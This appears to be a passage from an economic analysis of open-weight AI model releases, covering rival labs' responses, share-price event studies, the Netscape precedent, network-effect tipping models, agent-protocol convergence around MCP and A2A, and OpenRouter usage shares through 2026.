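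| 6 October | Mistral opens a preview of Mistral Large 4 and plans to publish the weights on 27 October |
| 15 October | Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open |
| 16 October | Reflection publishes the weights of Beam |
| 29 October | Mistral publishes the weights of Mistral Large 4 |

Reflection and Mistral had announced their models' scores, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either lab could publish its own weights. Lambert saw this as a sign of how fierce the competition had become. The table's August entry also comes from his account. If Muse Spark Open is based on that version, as he thinks likely, both labs had two months' notice that it was coming.

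Reflection did not visibly change its plans after Meta's release, and published Beam the next day. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, had earlier given 25 January 2027 as its middle estimate for the release of Reflection's flagship weights, with a 10% chance of publication by 15 October. Reflection had missed earlier targets, so Meta's release did not delay publication. It probably did not bring the date forward by much either, since Reflection had already opened early access ten days before.

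Beam's selling point, its low token use, was not a reaction to Meta either. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that during training Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens, which should lower the cost of each finished task. The company had already described this penalty on 5 October.

Mistral released Large 4 two days later than planned. On 6 October, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported the original release date and a plan for about three weeks of testing by developers, security specialists and governments. On 29 October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release. Mistral had used the interval for more training as well as testing. A two-day delay is too short to count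 as a change of plan, and the extra training may have been planned from the start.

That training lifted Mistral past GLM-5.3, the best Chinese model in its comparison, on at least one test. According to Mistral, three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, raised its score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. GLM-5.3 scored 40%, and Muse Spark Open scored 6%, below even Mistral's preview. Mistral chose which tests to show, but the jump illustrates how quickly a lab can pass a rival in the last stage of development.

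This is not strong evidence that free models fail to deter research, because Reflection and Mistral had already paid for most of their training. Mistral had run 4,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for about two months, and Reflection had used 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning alone. Both were in the same position as the lab that has spent $70 million of its $100 million and should finish.

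Both labs were also already competing with free Chinese models stronger than Meta's, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) presents a still older Chinese model as Beam's target. Well before October, Chinese releases had probably reduced what either lab could earn. Meta's release may have reduced it further, because Western customers tend to prefer Western models.

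A more serious limitation is that labs rarely announce research they decided not to start. The October releases come from two labs that had gone ahead, so they can't show how many others had given up. (The next section looks at labs that stopped training.)

Reflection's later spending should be better evidence of deterrence than Beam's release date. In June 2026, Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection would pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion. FutureSearch reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the binding commitment is nearer $450 million. Reflection can therefore still reconsider its next model in response to what Meta publishes, and a cancellation would be some evidence of deterrence.

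### Reasons to train a model anyway

A rival may doubt that the releases will continue. Mistral's main run took two months, and a lab also needs time to prepare, so a lab that starts today will compete with next year's free models. In the example, the run is worth starting unless the lab thinks the chance that a similar free model will exist when the run ends is above about 64%. Meta's closed release in April 2026 gave its rivals a good reason to lower their estimates of that chance.

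Patent-race theory gives rivals reason to doubt that a leading firm will keep releasing free models. Fudenberg and colleagues treat a threat as credible only if the company would still want to carry it out when the time came. By that standard, a promise of more free models is believable from a firm that sells cloud computing, but not from one that publishes only to discourage rivals. Weights that a firm has already published deter rivals less as better models appear.

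Some customers also want a model from a particular country or supplier. Mistral advertises Large 4 as a basis for "sovereign AI", trained from scratch on European infrastructure. A European government can run Muse Spark Open on its own machines, but it would still depend on an American company for the next version. Reflection found government customers before it had an open model. FutureSearch dates Reflection's agreement with the US Department of Energy, which covers 17 national laboratories, and its agreements for Pentagon networks to May 2026.

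Demand of this kind could still justify the training run in the example if customers who would not use the free model brought in about $47 million of extra income. But nationality protects Mistral from Meta better than it protects Reflection, because an American agency that avoids Chinese models can use Meta's. Reflection has to offer something besides nationality. Its model, Beam, has a less restrictive licence than Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Marshall calculates needs about 1.8 times as much computing per token. The saving per task is harder to judge because Meta has not published how many tokens its model typically uses.

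A free model may also teach rivals how to train a better one. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) models a similar trade-off for patents, in which an inventor's disclosure makes a rival less likely to obtain a patent but also makes the rival's research cheaper. With AI, the free model discourages the rival's research by lowering prices instead of by reducing its chance of a patent. Once the free model has cut the value of success to $120 million, the lab's run becomes worthwhile again if what it learns brings the cost below $72 million. Smaller improvements in both the cost and the chance of success can also be enough. With a cost of $80 million and a 70% chance of success, the run has an expected gain of $4 million.

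How much a rival learns depends on what the firm publishes with the weights. The training tools that PyTorch describes for Muse Spark Open mainly help people who build on Meta's model. Reflection went further and published Beam's post-training recipes along with its weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Those recipes cover the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent, and a lab could apply some of them to its own base model. A dominant firm that wanted to discourage competing base models would publish its weights and keep its training methods secret. Most large firms already keep at least part of their methods secret, but they would have reason to do so even if they didn't want to deter anyone.

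## Do rivals leave the market, change business or answer with a release of their own?

In 2024, six Chinese start-ups were known for training their own large language models: Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. They had to sell those models in competition with free ones from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Two stopped training large base models and moved into more specialised work. The other four kept training them and published weights of their own.

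The two companies that left had both started to leave before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. Their departures therefore don't fit the account in DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), which says the six companies followed similar paths until the shock of DeepSeek sent them in different directions.

| Date | DeepSeek | The six start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Releases V2 | |
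| Mid-2024 | | 01.AI gives up training foundation models |
| End of 2024 | Releases V3 (26 December) | Baichuan starts to cut back its base models |
| January 2025 | Releases R1 (20 January) | 01.AI announces its change of plan |
| February 2025 | | Moonshot publishes a small model, Moonlight |
| July 2025 | | Moonshot publishes K2, Zhipu GLM-4.5 and StepFun Step 3 |
| October 2025 | | MiniMax publishes M2 |
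| January 2026 | | Zhipu and MiniMax list their shares in Hong Kong |
| June 2026 | | StepFun reportedly prepares to file for a listing |
| July 2026 | | Moonshot launches K3 |
| September 2026 | | Moonshot reportedly files for a listing |

### The two that left

Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) is the source of the dates for 01.AI and Baichuan. 01.AI turned to systems for particular industries, such as gaming and legal services, and Baichuan turned to healthcare. KrASIA, translating an article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, had already reported in 2024 that two of the six companies, which the article did not name, had shrunk their pre-training teams and moved people to applications. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, and it produces the base model.

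01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced the change only in January 2025. TechNode reported that the company would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and build smaller, faster ones that could make money. Dating the exit from this announcement would place it in the same month as R1's release, about half a year too late. The announcement also suggests that 01.AI stopped competing to build the largest models but did not stop training altogether.

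R1 may have discouraged both companies from coming back, but it can't explain why they left, though earlier free models might. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and DeepSeek's V2 came out shortly before 01.AI changed course. KrASIA reports that after Llama 2's release, one customer cut its offer to one of the six to a tenth of the original price. That is the most direct evidence from the six that a dominant firm's free model reduced a smaller lab's income, but it concerns a single unnamed customer. An account manager at an AI company also told 36Kr that customers with their own engineers had stopped paying for models and started building on open ones, and that customers without engineers now expected to pay less.

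The same article gives several other reasons for leaving:

- **Money.** One estimate put the chips needed to train GPT-5 at more than $700 million, about as much as one of the six typically raised in a whole funding round. Training took at least 70% of these companies' computing budgets, so giving up pre-training was the quickest way to save.
- **Price cuts.** Chinese developers cut their prices repeatedly in 2024, hoping to win customers for more profitable services. According to the account manager, most AI companies instead saw their income from business customers halve in the first half of the year.
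- **Technical uncertainty.** OpenAI had stopped publishing detailed reports on its methods, and Chinese labs had used those reports as a guide.

Chips were scarce as well as expensive. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how American export controls had cut Chinese labs off from the most powerful chips since October 2022.

The chip shortage affected all six companies, as well as DeepSeek, so it can't by itself explain why two left and four stayed. It could still have pushed out the companies with the least money or the weakest models. Price cuts are harder to treat as a separate cause because free models helped drive prices down.

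KrASIA's description of one company that left the market suggests that free models did not push it out. The company earned most of its 2024 revenue from a productivity tool that it sold abroad, and it was gradually replacing its own model in that tool with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, closed models that it had to pay for. It might well have made the same choice if nobody had published any weights, as long as it could rent a better model for less than it cost to train one.

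### The four that stayed

Moonshot lost more users than most but put more effort into base models. Monthly users of its chatbot, Kimi, fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million by September 2025, according to Caixin. During that period, R1 was released and larger companies advertised heavily. ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular Chinese chatbot, reached 172 million monthly users. Moonshot responded by devoting 80% of its effort to foundational research, and in July 2025 it published the trillion-parameter model K2.

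The other three kept competing but found different customers. Zhipu installs models on the computers of companies and government bodies. MiniMax has focused on consumers and on users outside China. StepFun supplies models to makers of phones and cars, and DoNews reports that its models run on more than 42 million devices. In support of this strategy, the article argues that developers who rent a model over the internet will switch to whichever is cheapest, while a phone maker that has built a model into its product will find switching much harder. *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026) lists the phone maker ZTE and several component and device manufacturers among StepFun's investors, so some of the companies that could use its models also own part of it.

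Three of the four published large models within three weeks of each other. K2 came out on 11 July 2025 and GLM-4.5 on 28 July. StepFun announced Step 3 on 25 July and, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰*, promised to release the weights on 31 July. R1 had come out six months earlier, long enough to train a new model in response. But Shanghai's annual AI conference also took place in late July, and many companies save their announcements for it.

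The better evidence that open releases provoke more open releases comes from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such decisions partly to competitive pressure, because customers had come to expect models they could download under a permissive licence. Existing open developers also relaxed their terms. Alibaba had restricted some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, but published Qwen3 in April 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use.

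Companies had reasons to publish besides competition. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers gain credibility abroad from open work and that the Chinese government has encouraged open-source technology since at least 2017. Some companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, had published models before R1, so R1 probably did more to strengthen an existing tendency than to create one.

American firms responded similarly. OpenAI published gpt-oss seven months after R1, and Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025. Taboga interprets these releases as large firms supplying the free layer themselves while still charging for what surrounds it. Few smaller labs can do that, since they have little else to sell.

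### Stock-market listings

A lab that keeps training models in competition with free ones needs someone to cover its losses. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the date given in SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025), and MiniMax followed the same month. *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (Liu, 2026) puts Zhipu's proceeds at $535 million, which would cover less than ten months of losses at the rate of the first half of 2025.

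Listing is therefore a way to stay in the market, and it is weak evidence of whether a free model was doing damage. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reports that Shanghai's stock exchange also changed its rules in June 2026, opening a route to listing for promising AI companies that did not yet have much revenue. Not every lab needed to list. StepFun raised $717 million privately in January 2026, more than either Zhipu or MiniMax raised by listing, and was completing a round of almost $2.5 billion in May.

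Moonshot has done best with investors. Meinhardt and colleagues put its value at about $4 billion in December 2025. In September 2026, after the success of K3, DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported a funding round that valued the company at $50 billion and a plan to raise $3 billion from a listing. Moonshot and Zhipu have, at least for now, disproved Lee's 2025 prediction that China would end up with three major developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

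### Share prices after R1 and K3

Share prices can show how investors expect a release to affect other companies, long before those companies announce any change of plan. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared price changes around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3. For each company or index, he calculated the percentage change from the close on the first day of a short window to the close on the last day.

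The window for K3 runs from 15 to 17 July 2026, around its launch on 16 July. The window for R1 runs from 24 to 27 January 2025, starting four days after its release. Taboga started the R1 window late because investors seem to have reacted only after seeing download figures and outside analyses. He acknowledges that the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
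| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 it was the chip makers. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview, a comparable model, and put the computing cost of training its base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Estimates for the largest Llama 3.1 model were around $170 million. Investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips, although analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures. So far the investors have been wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025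 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026.

K3 was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the highest-scoring open model. Taboga therefore thinks investors saw K3 as a new competitor selling at existing prices, which would hurt the companies with the most similar products.

He argues that Zhipu and MiniMax fell so much further than Alibaba because customers rarely buy a model alone. They buy a service that also includes software for managing the model's work, connections to other programs, search, enough computers to answer quickly and a contract with someone they can hold responsible. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi have many of these assets, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on the quality of their models.

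Moonshot has few such assets either. Within days of launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Its rise in value shows that a lab dependent on its model can gain as much from its own good release as it loses from someone else's.

Taboga warns that his figures are not estimates of what the releases caused. An event study normally removes the part of a price change that the wider market can explain:

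abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading. World technology shares fell 4.4% in the K3 window. If α were zero and Zhipu's shares usually moved three times as much as world technology shares, the market would account for about 13 percentage points of Zhipu's fall, leaving about 22 to explain. Taboga did not make this adjustment. Any estimate of Zhipu's β would be rough because its shares had been trading for only six months.

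The adjustment would not remove news about particular companies, and Zhipu and MiniMax had some. 杨 (2026), in *消息称阶跃星辰最快周一申请赴港 IPO，估值或达 120 亿美元*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that early investors in both companies would be free to sell their shares in July 2026, after large gains. If Zhipu's restriction on these sales lasted six months from its listing, it ended about a week before the K3 window. Chan (2026), in *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI*, reported on 9 July that investors were already selling AI shares to take profits. Taboga's list of other news in the window leaves out the end of these restrictions. This is a serious omission because sales by early investors would lower Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices but not Alibaba's or Tencent's, the same pattern he attributes to complementary assets.

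The two windows are also hard to compare because Zhipu and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025. R1 may have damaged their prospects as much as K3 did without the table showing it. When Moonshot launched K3, it had promised the weights but not yet released them, so the price changes reflect both a strong new competitor and the expectation of open weights. A closed model of the same quality might have had much the same effect.

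Even so, a 35% fall in two days is very large, and Zhipu had just lost its position as the maker of the best open model. Taboga's reading is therefore plausible, and it fits StepFun's decision to tie itself to phone makers, but his data don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Character.AI

Outside China, Character.AI gave up its own base models after Llama's release. KrASIA reports that the Californian start-up, whose users talk to fictional characters, announced in August 2024 that it would move away from pre-training and work with other developers' models. It said this would let it concentrate on post-training and on its fast-growing service.

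Meta had released Llama 3.1 a month earlier, so Character.AI had access to a free model good enough for its purpose. But its founders left for Google at the same time, and Google licensed its technology. Losing the people who designed its models gives a company a strong reason to stop training them, whatever free models are available. Free models may mainly have made it cheaper to stop.

### Netscape and the free browser

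In the browser market of the 1990s, a large firm gave away what a smaller one sold. Netscape made the leading web browser and charged companies for it. From 1995, Microsoft offered its own browser, Internet Explorer, for free, and later built it into Windows. In January 1998, Netscape stopped charging for its browser and announced that it would publish the source code. By the end of the year, it had agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL.

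Netscape therefore changed its business, answered with an open release and lost its independence, all within a year. The release did not save the company, though the published code eventually became the basis of the Firefox browser. Microsoft also relied on more than a free browser. In 2001 an American appeals court found that it had broken the law through, among other things, restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers, but declined to condemn it for giving the browser away.

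Internet Explorer was free but closed, so Netscape could not build on it as a lab can build on open weights. Openness also limits what the publisher can do after it has beaten its rivals. Microsoft waited five years after Internet Explorer 6 to release version 7, and nobody else could develop the program in the meantime. If Meta stopped improving an open model, other companies could continue from the published weights.

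Taboga compares open weights with open-source software such as Linux. Sellers of closed software survived because many customers wanted support and a complete system, and because free components made the market grow. Several profited from the free products. Microsoft now supports Linux on its cloud service, and Oracle, which sells databases, bought the developer of the free database MySQL. But firms whose main product had a free substitute still lost money. Open weights depend more on their publishers than much early open-source software did, because volunteers can maintain a program but can't pay for a large training run.

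### Which response is most common, and how to test the cause

Publishing weights was the most common response among the six start-ups, since all four that stayed did it, and changing business was second. Baidu and OpenAI also published weights. This count probably overstates how common open releases are, because labs announce releases but tend to give up training quietly. It also covers only six of China's best-funded start-ups, and a lab with less money would have found it harder to stay.

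To find out whether free releases cause labs to leave the market, a researcher would need to compare labs that a release affected to different degrees. Suppose a large firm unexpectedly published a strong text model. Over the next year, labs that made text models cut their pre-training spending by 40% on average, and labs that made speech or video models cut theirs by 25%. A chip shortage or a lack of funding would affect both groups, so the 15-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the release's effect. The estimate would be fair only if both groups would otherwise have changed their spending by the same percentage.

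Such a study would need many more than six labs, including those that failed before anyone wrote about them. It would also need the date of each lab's decision, which can be hard to establish. 01.AI, for example, announced its decision half a year after making it. Computing time used for pre-training would be a better measure than public statements, but labs rarely disclose it.

Meta withheld the weights of its new model in April 2026 and resumed publishing in August. Whether other labs began training base models during that pause is only a weak test of whether Meta's free models had been deterring them. Four months is a short time to plan and fund a large training run, and free Chinese models remained available throughout, so even a lab that Meta had deterred had little reason to start.

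## Does the market settle on one model family or one protocol?

Developers have largely settled on one protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and another for connecting agents to each other, but not on one family of models. Alibaba's Qwen leads by a wide margin among models that people adapt, while DeepSeek leads among models that developers rent through OpenRouter. The leader in rented models has changed several times since 2024. Users gain more when others choose the same protocol than when others choose the same model.

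### Network effects and tipping

A product has a network effect when each user benefits from other people's use of it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this benefit. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software. A common make of car is easier to repair because more mechanics know how to fix it. A protocol works mostly like the computer, because suppliers write connections for the protocol that many applications support, and application developers choose the protocol that has many connections. A model family is closer to the car, since a popular one has more guides, published adaptations and engineers who know its faults.

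Buyers often have to choose before they know how many others will follow. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay

r + v(yᵉ)

where r is the product's value on its own and v(yᵉ) is the extra value of a network of the expected size yᵉ. If everyone expects one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it will dominate. With the same costs and tastes but other expectations, several sellers can share the market. This happens only if the products are incompatible. When they all work together, every buyer belongs to one large network, and in the model identical sellers end up with equal shares.

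*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) added the effect of chance. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers don't yet prefer either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers happen to use one side, the others have good reason to join them, so a dog running into the road at the right moment could determine which side they settle on.

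In Arthur's formal model, people arrive one at a time in random order and permanently choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each person values the preferred technology $20 more, and every earlier user of a technology adds $1 to its value. As long as neither technology leads by more than 20 users, people follow their own preferences, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Eventually one technology gets more than 20 users ahead by chance, and from then on even people who prefer the other one choose it. A technology that is seven users ahead has about a two-in-three chance of winning.

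Arthur concluded that the better technology may not win, that nobody can predict the winner from costs and tastes alone, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. He assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their price, which fits an open protocol quite well. His assumption that people never change their choice fits AI models badly.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought this literature exaggerated the problem. They argued that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects, because companies that would all gain from a common standard can agree on one.

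### When an even split is stable

A small model shows how strong the network effect must be to overcome differences in taste. Let x be how much more a user values standard A than standard B, ignoring other people's choices. Tastes are spread evenly from −t to t. Let L be A's lead, meaning A's share of users minus B's share. Each user also gains b × L from choosing A, so a user picks A if

x + bL > 0, or x > −bL.

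The full range of tastes has length 2t, and the part above −bL has length t + bL. A's new share is therefore (t + bL) / 2t and B's is (t − bL) / 2t. Subtracting one from the other gives

new lead = (b / t) × old lead.

An exactly even split stays even if nothing disturbs it, but it recovers from a disturbance only if b is less than t. Suppose t is 10 and A leads by 60% to 40%. If b is 6, the lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, then to about 7, and the market returns to an even split. If b is 15, the lead grows to 30 points, then 45, then 67.5, and in the next round everyone uses A.

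Quality enters the model as q, the extra value that everyone sees in A. When b is less than t, A's lead settles at q / (t − b), as long as that is below 1. With t at 10, b at 6 and q at 1, A ends up with 62.5% of users, compared with 55% if there were no network effect. When b is 15 instead, A takes the whole market if it starts with more than 40% of users and loses everything if it starts with less, even though it is the better standard. If B already has all the users, A can win only if q is greater than b − t, which is 5 here, so a newcomer has to be much better to reverse an early lead.

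The model leaves out the money and effort needed to switch standards. Unlike a network effect, this barrier keeps users where they are, so it can preserve an even split as easily as a monopoly. The model also assumes that each user picks only one standard. If using both takes little money or effort, a user loses little by preferring the less popular one, which amounts to a lower b.

### How the agent protocols converged

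Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google followed in April. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, and Katz and Shapiro's theory suggests that a firm with a large network will tend to oppose compatibility. But the network that mattered here was the set of outside tools a model could reach, and OpenAI had no great lead in tools to protect. It had closed plugins, its own system for connecting ChatGPT to outside services, in 2024. By December 2025, there were more than 10,000 active MCP servers, the programs that offer a tool or data source through the protocol, according to Anthropic's figures in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*.

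MCP does not cover conversations between agents, but two other companies published protocols that do. IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 and donated it later that month to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google launched its Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April with more than 50 partner organisations and donated it to the same foundation in June.

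ACP lasted about five months as a separate project. On 29 August 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced on behalf of IBM and Google that the ACP team would stop active development and contribute its technology to A2A. IBM supplied a migration guide and an adapter that let agents built with its tools communicate through A2A. Blair, who had led ACP's development, joined A2A's steering committee, alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and four other companies.

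This is what tipping theory predicts for two incompatible standards that do the same job, but it also supports Liebowitz and Margolis, because IBM negotiated instead of waiting for users to leave. It gave up its own standard in return for a say in the common one. The announcement contains no usage figures, so it is unclear how far behind ACP had fallen.

Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP in December 2025, when it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (hungyichen.pages.dev, *AI Agent Protocol Wars*). A2A moved there in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reported that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, and the foundation announced in October that it had 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

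Shared governance through a foundation can help a protocol spread, because it reduces the risk that a competitor who wrote the specification will later change it in its own favour. Smaller labs still may not gain an equal say. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the foundation's main backers, and they can pay engineers to work on the specifications, including MCP's security rules.

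### Substitutes and complements among protocols

ACP and A2A were substitutes. Both carried messages between agents, so a company that supported one had little need for the other. MCP and A2A are complements. An insurer's agent might use MCP to look up a customer's policy in the insurer's database, then use A2A to ask a garage's agent for a repair estimate. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer that connects an agent to its tools and A2A as the horizontal layer that connects it to other agents. The move in August 2026 put both protocols under one foundation but did not merge them.

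In August 2026, the personal website veda.ng counted about 526 million monthly downloads of MCP's JavaScript and Python software kits, against 14 million for A2A's. Because the two protocols do different jobs, the gap mainly shows that connecting agents to tools is much more common than connecting agents to each other, not that MCP has beaten A2A. The figures also include automated downloads, which can repeat many times for one project.

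New protocols were still appearing in late 2026. Branscombe (2026) lists several in *The protocol proliferation problem*, and an analyst she interviewed called the situation a "land grab". Most of these protocols do jobs that neither MCP nor A2A was meant to do.

| Protocol | Where it began | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | Connecting an AI application to tools and data |
| A2A | Google | Messages between agents |
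| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | Messages between agents; now part of A2A |
| Agent Client Protocol | – | Connecting coding agents to code editors |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases through agents |
| AGNTCY | Cisco | Finding and identifying agents |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face | Finding tools and agents |
| AGTP | – | Carrying agents' traffic without HTTP, the web's usual protocol |

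Agentic Resource Discovery and AGNTCY overlap, so the market could settle on one of them. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. A large firm has more reason to compete for control of discovery than for control of message formats.

The newest survey, Edwards's *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (2026), supports this division between settled and unsettled layers. Edwards compared downloads, development activity and other public data from 19 November 2026, and found that developers had largely converged on MCP for tools and A2A for communication. No approach had won in identity, which covers whom an agent acts for and what it may do, but Edwards runs companies that work on digital identity, so he has an interest in that layer staying open. He also found that heavily announced protocols were often not the widely used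 ones, which is a good reason to discount A2A's list of more than 150 supporting organisations.

### Derivatives of Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama came out about six months before Alibaba's first Qwen and had an early lead among open models that people adapt. By mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), developers had published more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, 27,000 built on Llama and 6,000 built on DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, which suggests continued growth, though the two counts may use different definitions.

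Alibaba published Qwen in many sizes, for many tasks, and updated it often, so developers had reasons to choose it regardless of how many others used it. Its lead over Llama therefore does not prove that its popularity attracted more users. But some of the network effect that Katz and Shapiro find in car repair probably applies too. A developer who adapts Qwen can start from thousands of earlier adaptations, and a researcher can compare results with others who used it. The derivative totals are also cumulative. Llama keeps its 27,000 derivatives even if developers stop making new ones, so monthly counts of new derivatives would be better evidence of tipping.

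DeepSeek's models were rented more than Qwen's. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that on OpenRouter, from November 2024 to November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.6 trillion and Llama's 4.0 trillion. DeepSeek had about two and a half times Qwen's traffic, though only a twentieth as many derivatives. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's main models are very large, which makes them expensive to fine-tune but not hard to rent from a company that hosts them.

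### Shares of use on OpenRouter

Closed models from four American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, lost most of their share of OpenRouter's traffic in the first half of 2026. Taboga estimated their weekly use at three dates:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
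| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share barely changed in the year after DeepSeek R1's release, then fell by almost two-thirds in six months. Their volume still nearly tripled in those six months and grew about 39-fold over the whole period. Much of the growth in open models therefore came from new use rather than from customers leaving the four labs.

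The fall in share also exaggerates the labs' commercial losses, because tokens from closed models cost more. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied in July 2026, and all the remaining traffic went to open models, the four labs would have earned about 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens. Prices have changed since, so this is a rough illustration.

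Within two years, users of open models concentrated on DeepSeek, spread out, and then concentrated on DeepSeek again. Aubakirova and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, accounted for more than half of open-model tokens early in their study period. By late 2025, users had spread across five to seven models, and no open model consistently held more than about 25% of tokens. MiniMax had gone from nothing to substantial traffic in one quarter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, and an older version processed another 15 trillion. That gave DeepSeek 38% of all traffic, open and closed.

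Despite that high concentration, OpenRouter's leaders have been easy to replace, whereas tipping theory predicts that a leader's position becomes harder to attack. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 show similar movement. Tencent's Hy4 flash, launched in November, lost 65% of its traffic in one week, and the ten most-used models came from eight developers.

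### Why models are easier to change than protocols

A developer can change models without anyone else changing anything. On a service such as OpenRouter, the change may take one line of code, although the developer should then test the new model and rewrite instructions that suited the old one. To change protocols, the developer needs the other side of each connection to change too. An application that uses twenty outside tools would lose all twenty if it switched to a protocol that none of their suppliers supported. In the taste model, b is large for protocols and small for models.

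Users' tastes also differ more over models than over protocols, which makes t larger for models, because users have less reason to disagree over two protocols that send the same message. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every use. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people using models for role-play or translation mostly chose much weaker and cheaper ones.

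Once the market settles on one protocol, customers can switch models more easily. A company that has connected its database through MCP can use that connection with any model that supports the protocol, which now includes models from the largest labs. This follows from Katz and Shapiro's result that markets for compatible products do not tip toward a single product. MCP also helps smaller labs, because a new model can use thousands of existing tools from its first day. Without it, a lab with few customers would have to persuade tool suppliers to write connections for its model. However, MCP also makes it easier for the lab's customers to leave.

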